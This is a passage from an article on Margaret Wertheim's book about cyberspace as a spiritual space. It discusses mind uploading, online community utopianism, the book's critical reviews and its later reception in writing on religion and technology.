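In Gibson's *Neuromancer*, Case resents his body and wishes to escape it, and Dixie Flatline has done so. Dixie got his name when his brain activity went flat while he was connected to the network. Wertheim uses the term "cyber-soul" for the immortal digital self that advocates of cyberspace imagine. She sees behind this idea a growing belief that "an information code", not the atoms of the body, defines a person.

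The whole proposal depends on that belief. Memories do depend on how brain cells connect, but a copy of the connections would not necessarily be the same person. If a scan left the patient alive, two people would have the same memories, and the patient would still be facing death. An advocate can reply that only the pattern matters in survival, and better scanning would not settle that disagreement. The cyber-soul is also less immaterial than its name suggests, because a pattern must always be held in some machine, whereas Christians believed that God could sustain a soul without one.

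Wertheim traces the idea to Pythagoras, the Greek philosopher of the sixth century BC. He taught that numbers were the essence of reality, and he identified them with the gods. The soul was mathematical too, and after death it returned to the realm of the number-gods. Wertheim calls the modern version, in which digital code replaces the numbers, "cyber-Pythagoreanism". She can connect the two through physics, which in her account inherited the Pythagorean search for mathematics behind appearances. The resemblance is striking, but Moravec had a much closer source in modern genetics, and his argument doesn't depend on Pythagoras. The Pythagorean ancestry better explains why a soul made of code appealed to people than how engineers came to think of one.

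### Immortality without duties

Wertheim is most troubled that the cyber-soul "has no moral context". Pythagoras, like Christians after him, tied the soul's fate to how a person lived, and she says that removing this would have bankrupted his system. In the digital version, she writes, "One gets the immortality payoff of religion, but without any of the obligations." Dante places the dead according to what they did, whereas nothing in Moravec's scheme would keep a murderer out. An engineer could fairly defend uploading as medicine, since vaccines also protect the wicked and nobody thinks worse of them for it. That defence does not help those who offer uploading as a replacement for religion, who are the people Wertheim is criticising.

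She also finds the enthusiasts inconsistent about the body. Most want to be rid of its weaknesses, especially death, yet they "desire the sensations and the thrills of the flesh". Wanting pleasure without disease is consistent, but wanting to keep the body's pleasures is hard to reconcile with calling the body mere "meat".

According to Edwards, Wertheim stresses that orthodox Christianity "has always affirmed the value of the flesh" and told believers to live well in body as well as in spirit. Christian teaching held that believers would still have bodies in heaven, in glorified form. Her point complicates the comparison in her title, because a heaven for pure minds is closer to the Gnostic and Manichean beliefs that the Church condemned than to the heaven it promised.

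Wertheim argues that contempt for the body also has social consequences, because people need one another as physical beings. She says people who think a sick friend would be better off dead have little reason to nurse him. In support, she cites the journalist Paulina Borsook, who used the term "cyber-selfishness" for a libertarian culture among the Silicon Valley elite that avoided responsibility to physical communities. But Borsook's observation is about politics and does not show that dreams of uploading had made anyone a worse neighbour. Someone who hopes to be scanned one day has good reason to keep a sick friend alive until scanning is possible. Wertheim's worry applies better to people who already regard life in the body as an evil.

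Finally, she doubts that digital immortality is worth having. "What would one do with cyber-eternity?" she asks, since one can read Dante, Shakespeare and Einstein only so many times. Gibson seems to have had a similar thought, because Dixie Flatline asks Case to erase him when their job is done. Wertheim contrasts this with the Christian's eternal bliss in the presence of God. Her contrast will persuade believers, who expect God to be inexhaustible. For everyone else, boredom is a problem for any endless life, including one in heaven.

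### Cyber-Utopia

Her last chapter discusses a promise to the living, that online communities will be free of prejudice about sex and race. *Cyber-Utopia* (2010), by the same blogger, reports her examples. Howard Rheingold, an early writer on online communities, hoped that cyberspace might restore what people lost "when the malt shop became the mall". The entrepreneur Esther Dyson expected that people surrounded by so much information would value human connection more.

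Wertheim doubts the promised equality. She notes that women were not entirely welcome online, and her own chapter on MUDs gives evidence of this: players often harassed women to make them prove that they were "really" female. The anonymity that let men experiment with gender also led some women to defend their own. She also repeats the scholar Brian Connery's warning that the coffeehouses of earlier centuries, which enthusiasts liked to cite as a model of open debate, soon developed hierarchies and became exclusive.

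Wertheim takes the charge of imperialism from the critic Ziauddin Sardar, who saw cyberspace as "a new form of Western imperialism", while others saw it as a meeting of cultures. On this view, Westerners who keep remaking the world at a digital frontier turn other ways of life into curiosities and collectible "models", a process Sardar calls "the museumization of the world". The charge had some basis in the 1990s, when Americans had built most of the network and using it required a computer and a monthly fee. Judging whether the network turned living cultures into exhibits would require asking the people who belonged to them.

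Even so, Wertheim ends hopefully. She considers a network a good metaphor for human communities because it is a set of relationships whose strength depends on good connections between its parts. She concludes, "Any community that shares a 'world' is necessarily bound into a network of responsibility." The word "necessarily" is too strong, because people can use a network to threaten each other as easily as to greet each other. The MUD is a better argument for her view. Its players built a world together and could hurt one another in it, so they had reason to accept some duties to each other.

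Wertheim extends this idea to every kind of space. Metanexus quotes her as saying that "all spaces are necessarily the productions of specific communities", but also as denying that astronomical space is a mere figment. The two statements are compatible if communities produce conceptions of space, which lead them to notice some features of the world and overlook others. Wertheim hopes that people who recognise this will be less quick to dismiss other conceptions, including the medieval one. This is a reason for tolerance, but it does not show that a conception of heaven describes anything real. Cyberspace is the exception, because people made the space itself as well as the conception of it. Yet in her closing lines, which Tofts quotes, Wertheim compares her generation to Copernicus, "privileged to witness the dawning of a new kind of space", but Copernicus believed he was describing an arrangement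 of planets that people had not made.

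## Reviews and later use of the book

Reviews in 1999 and 2000 ranged from admiring to exasperated. The reviewer for MIT Technology Review found Wertheim's case "remarkably convincing", mainly because she showed how closely Western theology and cosmology had followed changing ideas of space. Kirkus Reviews called the book "dense but marvelously provocative", though it complained that she spent too long on Dante and Renaissance art. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly called it "serious and intriguing, if far-fetched". The physicist who reviewed it for Physics World found it "downright painful to read" and doubted that any reader would enjoy it.

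Publications outside the computer press also covered the book. The political weekly *New Statesman* reviewed it in *Star wars* (1999), and Sally Munt wrote a four-page review for the academic journal *New Media and Society*. *In Trust*, a magazine for people who govern theological schools, reprinted Pizzichini's *Financial Times* review.

The most and least persuaded of these reviewers described the network in similar terms but disagreed about whether such a description leaves anything out. MIT Technology Review's reviewer called it a tangle of telephone wires, transistors, TV screens and transfer protocols, and Physics World's called it a bunch of files shifting from one computer to another.

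### The word "space"

The Metanexus reviewer thought that Wertheim had taken a figure of speech literally. The reviewer argued that "space" is pure imagery outside physics and geometry, and that a good image can lead people to "mistake the map for the mountain". The reviewer suggested that Wertheim might never have written the book if online activity as a whole had been called something else, such as "cyberium".

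The same reviewer then tried to describe the internet without spatial language, but kept using words like "world", "realm", "domain" and "region". This experiment supports Wertheim better than her own list of accepted uses, because it suggests that people would have pictured the network as a place whatever Gibson had called it. But it may only show how English works, since phrases like "fall in love" and "get into trouble" also use spatial language for things that aren't places.

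Wertheim replies to such doubts that Westerners have been "so trained – so brainwashed" to think of space as physical that they can hardly think of it any other way (p. 71). The reviewer wondered whether the difficulty came from brainwashing or from using the word "space" properly. An appeal to brainwashing cannot settle the matter, since anyone could defend any unusual use of a word the same way.

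The reviewer's more serious complaint is that Wertheim treats every kind of space as the product of a community, and so puts the space that astronomers measure and the spaces of metaphor into "one big grab-bag". She then has trouble explaining why physicists' findings so often surprise them, as the expanding universe surprised Einstein. Players of a MUD can't make that kind of discovery about a tree house in the game, because it consists only of its description.

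The reviewer defended physicists against the charge of arrogance over string theory, arguing that they adopt extra dimensions because these might account for the known forces and particles, and will drop them if a better model appears. This describes the science fairly, but Wertheim had criticised only "some hyperspace physicists", and people can promote a provisional theory as if it were settled.

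### A physicist's objections

The Physics World reviewer accused Wertheim of ignoring the many spaces that physicists already use besides physical space. Examples included Hilbert space, in which quantum physicists represent the possible states of an atom, and the phase diagram of helium-3, which charts the conditions under which that substance takes its different forms. The reviewer suggested that reductionists, who hope to explain the mind through its physical parts, might find the spirit "romping around" in a space of this general sort. The mind could then have a place within physics, for instance in a space where each point represents a complete state of a brain and a train of thought is a path from point to point.

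Wertheim's chapter on cyberspace does explain one such space, phase space, but she uses it to defend the word "space" and never asks whether a mind could exist in it. Judging by her chapter on hyperspace, she would answer that a space of brain states still describes only matter, and so leaves everything in one physical category. That answer will satisfy people who already believe that the mind is more than matter. Scaruffi noticed the same gap, remarking that she never quite explains what the geometry of space and time cannot explain.

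The reviewer was also baffled that anyone could find cyberspace liberating. The review called it "perhaps the most boring mechanistic object in our entire world" and said that engineers understood every step of its working. If Wertheim valued cyberspace because her position there did not obey Newton's law of motion, the reviewer asked, why did the flights of our own thoughts not count for as much? Her best answer is that thoughts are private, whereas a MUD is a mental arena that people share. But that makes company the attraction, and people can also enjoy company in physical space, where Newton's law applies.

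Much of the Physics World reviewer's irritation came from reading the book as an announcement that Wertheim had "at last discovered the true space for the human soul". This mistakes her diagnosis for an endorsement. Wark, who shared a stage with her at Sydney Town Hall that year, called her "rightly sceptical" of transcendent claims and said the book explained where bad ideas about cyberspace come from. Publishers Weekly's one-paragraph review reported that she saw cause for both celebration and worry. The Metanexus reviewer was uneasy at what sounded like a glamorising of words on monitors, then pleasantly surprised by her criticism of its missing ethics, which the Physics World review does not mention.

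Wertheim was partly responsible for the Physics World reviewer's mistake about her view of salvation. She rejects digital immortality, but she also argues in her own voice that cyberspace is real, immaterial and beyond physics. The reviewer correctly attributed this second view to her, and it was the one a physicist had most reason to dispute. Friendly reviewers also read the book as an endorsement. Kirkus said that she built a strong case "for the spirituality of cyberspace", and MIT Technology Review's reviewer concluded that the spirit-self could finally spread its wings online.

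### Medieval art in computer jargon

Tofts, writing in RealTime, objected to the computer terms that Wertheim applies to the Middle Ages, such as the "virtual Dante" and the hyperlinked Arena Chapel. He accepted the underlying comparison. Other writers, including Stephen Holtzman and Brenda Laurel, had already shown that immersion, the sense of being inside a depicted scene, has a long history. But he thought the computer terms implied more than immersion. Giotto, he wrote, "was not, though, our first hypertext author", because medieval viewers read the world as a rigid hierarchy, and most visitors today would still expect the frescoes to tell one story in order.

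Some of Wertheim's labels hold up better than others. Calling Roger Bacon a champion of virtual reality is anachronistic but informative, since the designers of virtual reality share his aim. Her claim that the Arena Chapel offers "branching options" is harder to defend, because a visitor can look at the walls in any order but the story of Christ's life stays the same. Pizzichini called the comparison between Dante's blessed and the wizards of a MUD "dubious", since Dante's journey is a moral one that ends in perfection, but added that Wertheim was sensible enough not to pursue it.

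Tofts also found a contradiction between Wertheim's claim that cyberspace came from nothing, as "a new space that simply did not exist before", and her presentation of it as a return to medieval dualism. Kirkus had admired this combination as one of the book's "genius strokes". Most of the contradiction disappears if cyberspace is a new place of an old type, like a new church built on a medieval plan. Wertheim herself corrects enthusiasts who thought that nothing like cyberspace had ever existed. Her closing lines are harder to reconcile with this reading, because there she welcomes "a new kind of space", although on her own account that kind of space is old.

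Tofts was more disappointed by what the book leaves out. He wanted to know how people relate to cyberspace, "spiritually or any other way", and found mostly familiar material about swapping genders in MUDs and downloading the mind. Benedikt and Gibson had already described cyberspace in spiritual terms. The explanation of why the enthusiasm came when it did seemed new to him, but he thought it was the weakest argument in the book.

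### A worldwide religious revival?

Wertheim writes that "around the world, from Iran to Japan, religious fervour is on the rise". She suggests that at such a time it was perhaps inevitable that a new immaterial space would set off "a flood of techno-spiritual dreaming". Tofts called this speculation "unsupported by any research" and wrote that the book "just doesn't cut it" as sociology, though he still thought it a useful study of the history of ideas and the visual arts.

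The research he found missing could have included a survey of whether people with strong religious longings were more likely than others to go online, or to talk about the network in spiritual terms once they got there. If a worldwide revival caused the dreaming, it should also have appeared in Iran and Japan, not only in California. The Irish Times' *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace, by Margaret Wertheim*, a short notice of the paperback, says that these ideas excited California while other cultures took a more utilitarian view of the technology. One newspaper's impression is weak evidence, but most of the enthusiasts in the book worked in the United States, so a local explanation fits them at least as well as a global one.

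Scaruffi dismissed the companion argument, that America in the 1990s resembled late Rome, as "totally silly", because the collapse of the Soviet Union had just left the United States more powerful than any country before it. He was more interested in a question that Wertheim's argument raises: if Western society was looking for something its materialism did not provide, would it have used some other technology to fill that need had the internet not come along? If so, the longing would not depend on cyberspace being a space, and a history of space would explain less of the excitement than Wertheim believes.

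Wark questioned how many people felt the longing. Wark wrote that not everyone online wanted to leave this world, and that for many, cyberspace was an extension of it. They wanted something like the *agora*, the public meeting place of ancient Greek cities, and often wanted to meet in person the people they had come to know through radio, newspapers or the internet. The crowd at Wertheim's own event was an example. This objection doesn't dispute her account of the enthusiasts, but it limits the account to them.

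### The prose, and Slashdot's readers

On Slashdot, a website for programmers, Katz complained that the writing was "stiff, formal" and "densely academic", and that hardly anybody would know what "the spatial dualism of the Middle Ages" meant. He had a point about the phrase, which is an obscure name for a simple idea. Few other reviewers shared his view of the writing. Mitchell praised the "lucidity and passion" of the prose, and The Irish Times found the history "academic-lite".

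Katz also found the book "much too cold" because he saw the network's spirituality in the people on it, such as the elderly members of SeniorNet who said goodbye to their online friends before they died, or terminally ill children who exchanged hopeful messages in chat rooms. Wertheim writes warmly about MUD players, but she spends far more pages on cosmology than on people like these. Katz ended by declaring that "we do live in a radiant city", where people sometimes glimpse a new heaven, which is an example of the kind of talk Wertheim was trying to explain.

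Some of his readers took the opposite view. One traced the internet back to a caveman waving at another and insisted that only speed, range and bandwidth had changed since. Another wrote "there's no such thing as cyberspace. Get over it", and predicted that once everyone had access, the Web would seem no more mystical than cars or television. A third defended the idea by comparing it with money. Green paper is worth something only because enough people think so, and this reader argued that a shared image of cyberspace could be powerful in the same way without being true. Few of them seem to have read the book, so their comments are poor evidence about its quality, though they are better evidence that many people who understood the network well felt no religious excitement about it.

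### Errors and omissions

The Metanexus reviewer found three slips in the chapter on hyperspace. Wertheim dates Carl Friedrich Gauss's work to 1860 (p. 191), although he died in 1855. She calls Bernhard Riemann an Austrian (p. 204) and Theodor Kaluza a Pole (p. 206).

Wertheim is wrong about Riemann's nationality. He came from the Kingdom of Hanover and made his career at Göttingen, both in northern Germany. Kaluza was German too, but he came from Oppeln in Silesia, now the Polish city of Opole, which probably explains the confusion. The date for Gauss, which the reviewer took for a misprint, may be defensible, because Gauss kept his ideas about non-Euclidean geometry largely to himself and they became widely known when an editor began to publish his letters in 1860. None of these details affects her argument.

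The omissions the reviewer noted matter a little more. Wertheim discusses "cyber-resurrection" without mentioning the physicist Frank Tipler, whose *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) had argued at length that computers of the far future would bring back the dead. She also says, without giving a reference, that some physicists devised rivals to the big bang because they disliked its hint of Christianity (p. 176). Fred Hoyle, who helped create the rival steady-state theory in 1948, would have been a good example because he openly disliked the big bang's resemblance to Genesis.

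### A warning to Christians

In the *Christian Century* in December 2000, Edwards used the book to criticise his fellow Christians. Other reviewers had asked whether cyberspace resembled the Christian heaven, but he worried that Christians had come to imagine heaven much as enthusiasts imagined cyberspace. He wrote that Christians had at some point begun to play down the resurrection of the body in favour of a soul that lives on by itself. To him the "glorified body" of Christian tradition sounded "suspiciously like the cyber-soul", and the old promise of "pie in the sky" sounded like digital immortality without ethics. He therefore argued that Christians needed to add their own perspectives and cautions to the new world picture.

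Edwards does not say when or where the change in teaching happened, so his history is as imprecise as some of Wertheim's. But he makes better use than she does of the mismatch between a bodiless cyberspace and the Church's heaven of resurrected bodies. If many believers had already stopped expecting bodily resurrection, cyberspace resembles their heaven more closely, and its enthusiasts may have copied what Christians commonly imagined, even if theologians taught otherwise.

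### Later use

Wertheim returned to the subject in *Lost in Space*, an essay she wrote for *Seeing Further* (2010), a collection marking the 350th anniversary of the Royal Society. The essay went online in 2014. It retells the history from Dante to string theory in about twenty pages but barely mentions cyberspace. Wertheim discusses mind uploading only in one parenthesis, calling it "nothing more, though a good deal less, than a technological version of Heaven".

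Wertheim offers other signs that people have not accepted a purely physical universe. She begins with *Star Trek*, whose crew can set a course for any galaxy because they trust the laws of physics to be the same there, but she notes that television is also full of other planes of existence, from *The X-Files* to *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. By her account, John Locke had said society would need a science of mind alongside its science of bodies, and she reads Freud's psychoanalysis as a belated attempt at one. She finds the same refusal to accept a purely physical universe in creationism. Once space was continuous from earth to sky, she argues, nature seemed continuous from dead matter to apes to humans, and fundamentalists are resisting that whole picture as well as Darwin. She does not endorse their response, but she thinks they point to a real problem.

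The change makes her thesis stronger in one way, because it no longer depends on a passing mood about the internet. Scaruffi thought in 2015 that the book's final chapter, on online communities, had been outdated even in 1999. But the new examples are so varied that almost any interest in ghosts, therapy or scripture could count as a reaction to Newton. Creationism is a particularly doubtful example, because schools teach the same astronomy in Denmark and Tennessee but creationists are far more common in Tennessee, so something other than the shape of space must account for much of the difference.

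Wertheim closes the essay with a story from an anthropologist who had worked among the Himba of Namibia. A Himba man told him that each person is surrounded by a self-space that continually overlaps with those of other villagers. The man asked whether Westerners really saw the space between them as empty, and said, "How do you bear it?" The book had already used the term "self-space" in its chapter on cyberspace, but in this story people's self-spaces meet because they live in the same village.

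Scaruffi wrote that the religion Wertheim had described would soon become that of the Singularity, the predicted moment when machine intelligence moves beyond human control and understanding. In *Technology, ethics and religious language*, the historian Webster (2018) sketches how this could have happened. Some writers of the 1990s had begun to treat the internet as a being with a soul. John Perry Barlow, a campaigner for internet freedom, said that it seemed to be asking people to give it consciousness. Webster argues that people could easily move from this idea to that of a godlike mind spread across many machines.

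Webster studies what English-speaking writers, chiefly Christians, said about cyberspace between 1996 and 2001. He uses Wertheim's thesis to explain why people picture the internet as a place, when in a sense it exists only as a series of data transfers. He quotes her description of cyberspace as "an unexpected escape hatch from the physicalist dogma of the past three centuries" (p. 38). He does not claim that the book was influential, though he notes that its publisher, Virago, was hardly obscure.

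He also alters Wertheim's thesis. He accepts that there was an empty place in people's imaginations, but finds that the ideas that filled it came from several sources. One was the evolutionary theology of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, which reached Barlow through the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. Another was the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the earth as something like a single living system, mixed with the technopaganism that Erik Davis had described. Many of the enthusiasts were therefore drawing on twentieth-century ideas, not simply recovering Dante's heaven.

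Christian writers were mostly cautious or practical about the new medium. The philosopher Douglas Groothuis had objected in 1997 that the dream of leaving the body had no place for creation, incarnation or resurrection, so Edwards's warning was part of an argument that predated Wertheim's book. Brother Richard Oliver, a Benedictine monk who had pioneered his order's use of the Web, replied "Not yet to me, thank God" when asked whether God manifested himself in cyberspace.

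Webster explains the religious talk more simply than Wertheim does. Webster argues that English kept its Christian vocabulary even among people who had stopped calling themselves Christians, and that when a technology of vast and unpredictable power appeared, no other vocabulary seemed adequate. On this view, a programmer could call the network heavenly without feeling the lack of a soul or knowing anything about Newton. This explains casual remarks well, but is less convincing for people like Moravec, who proposed to build an afterlife.
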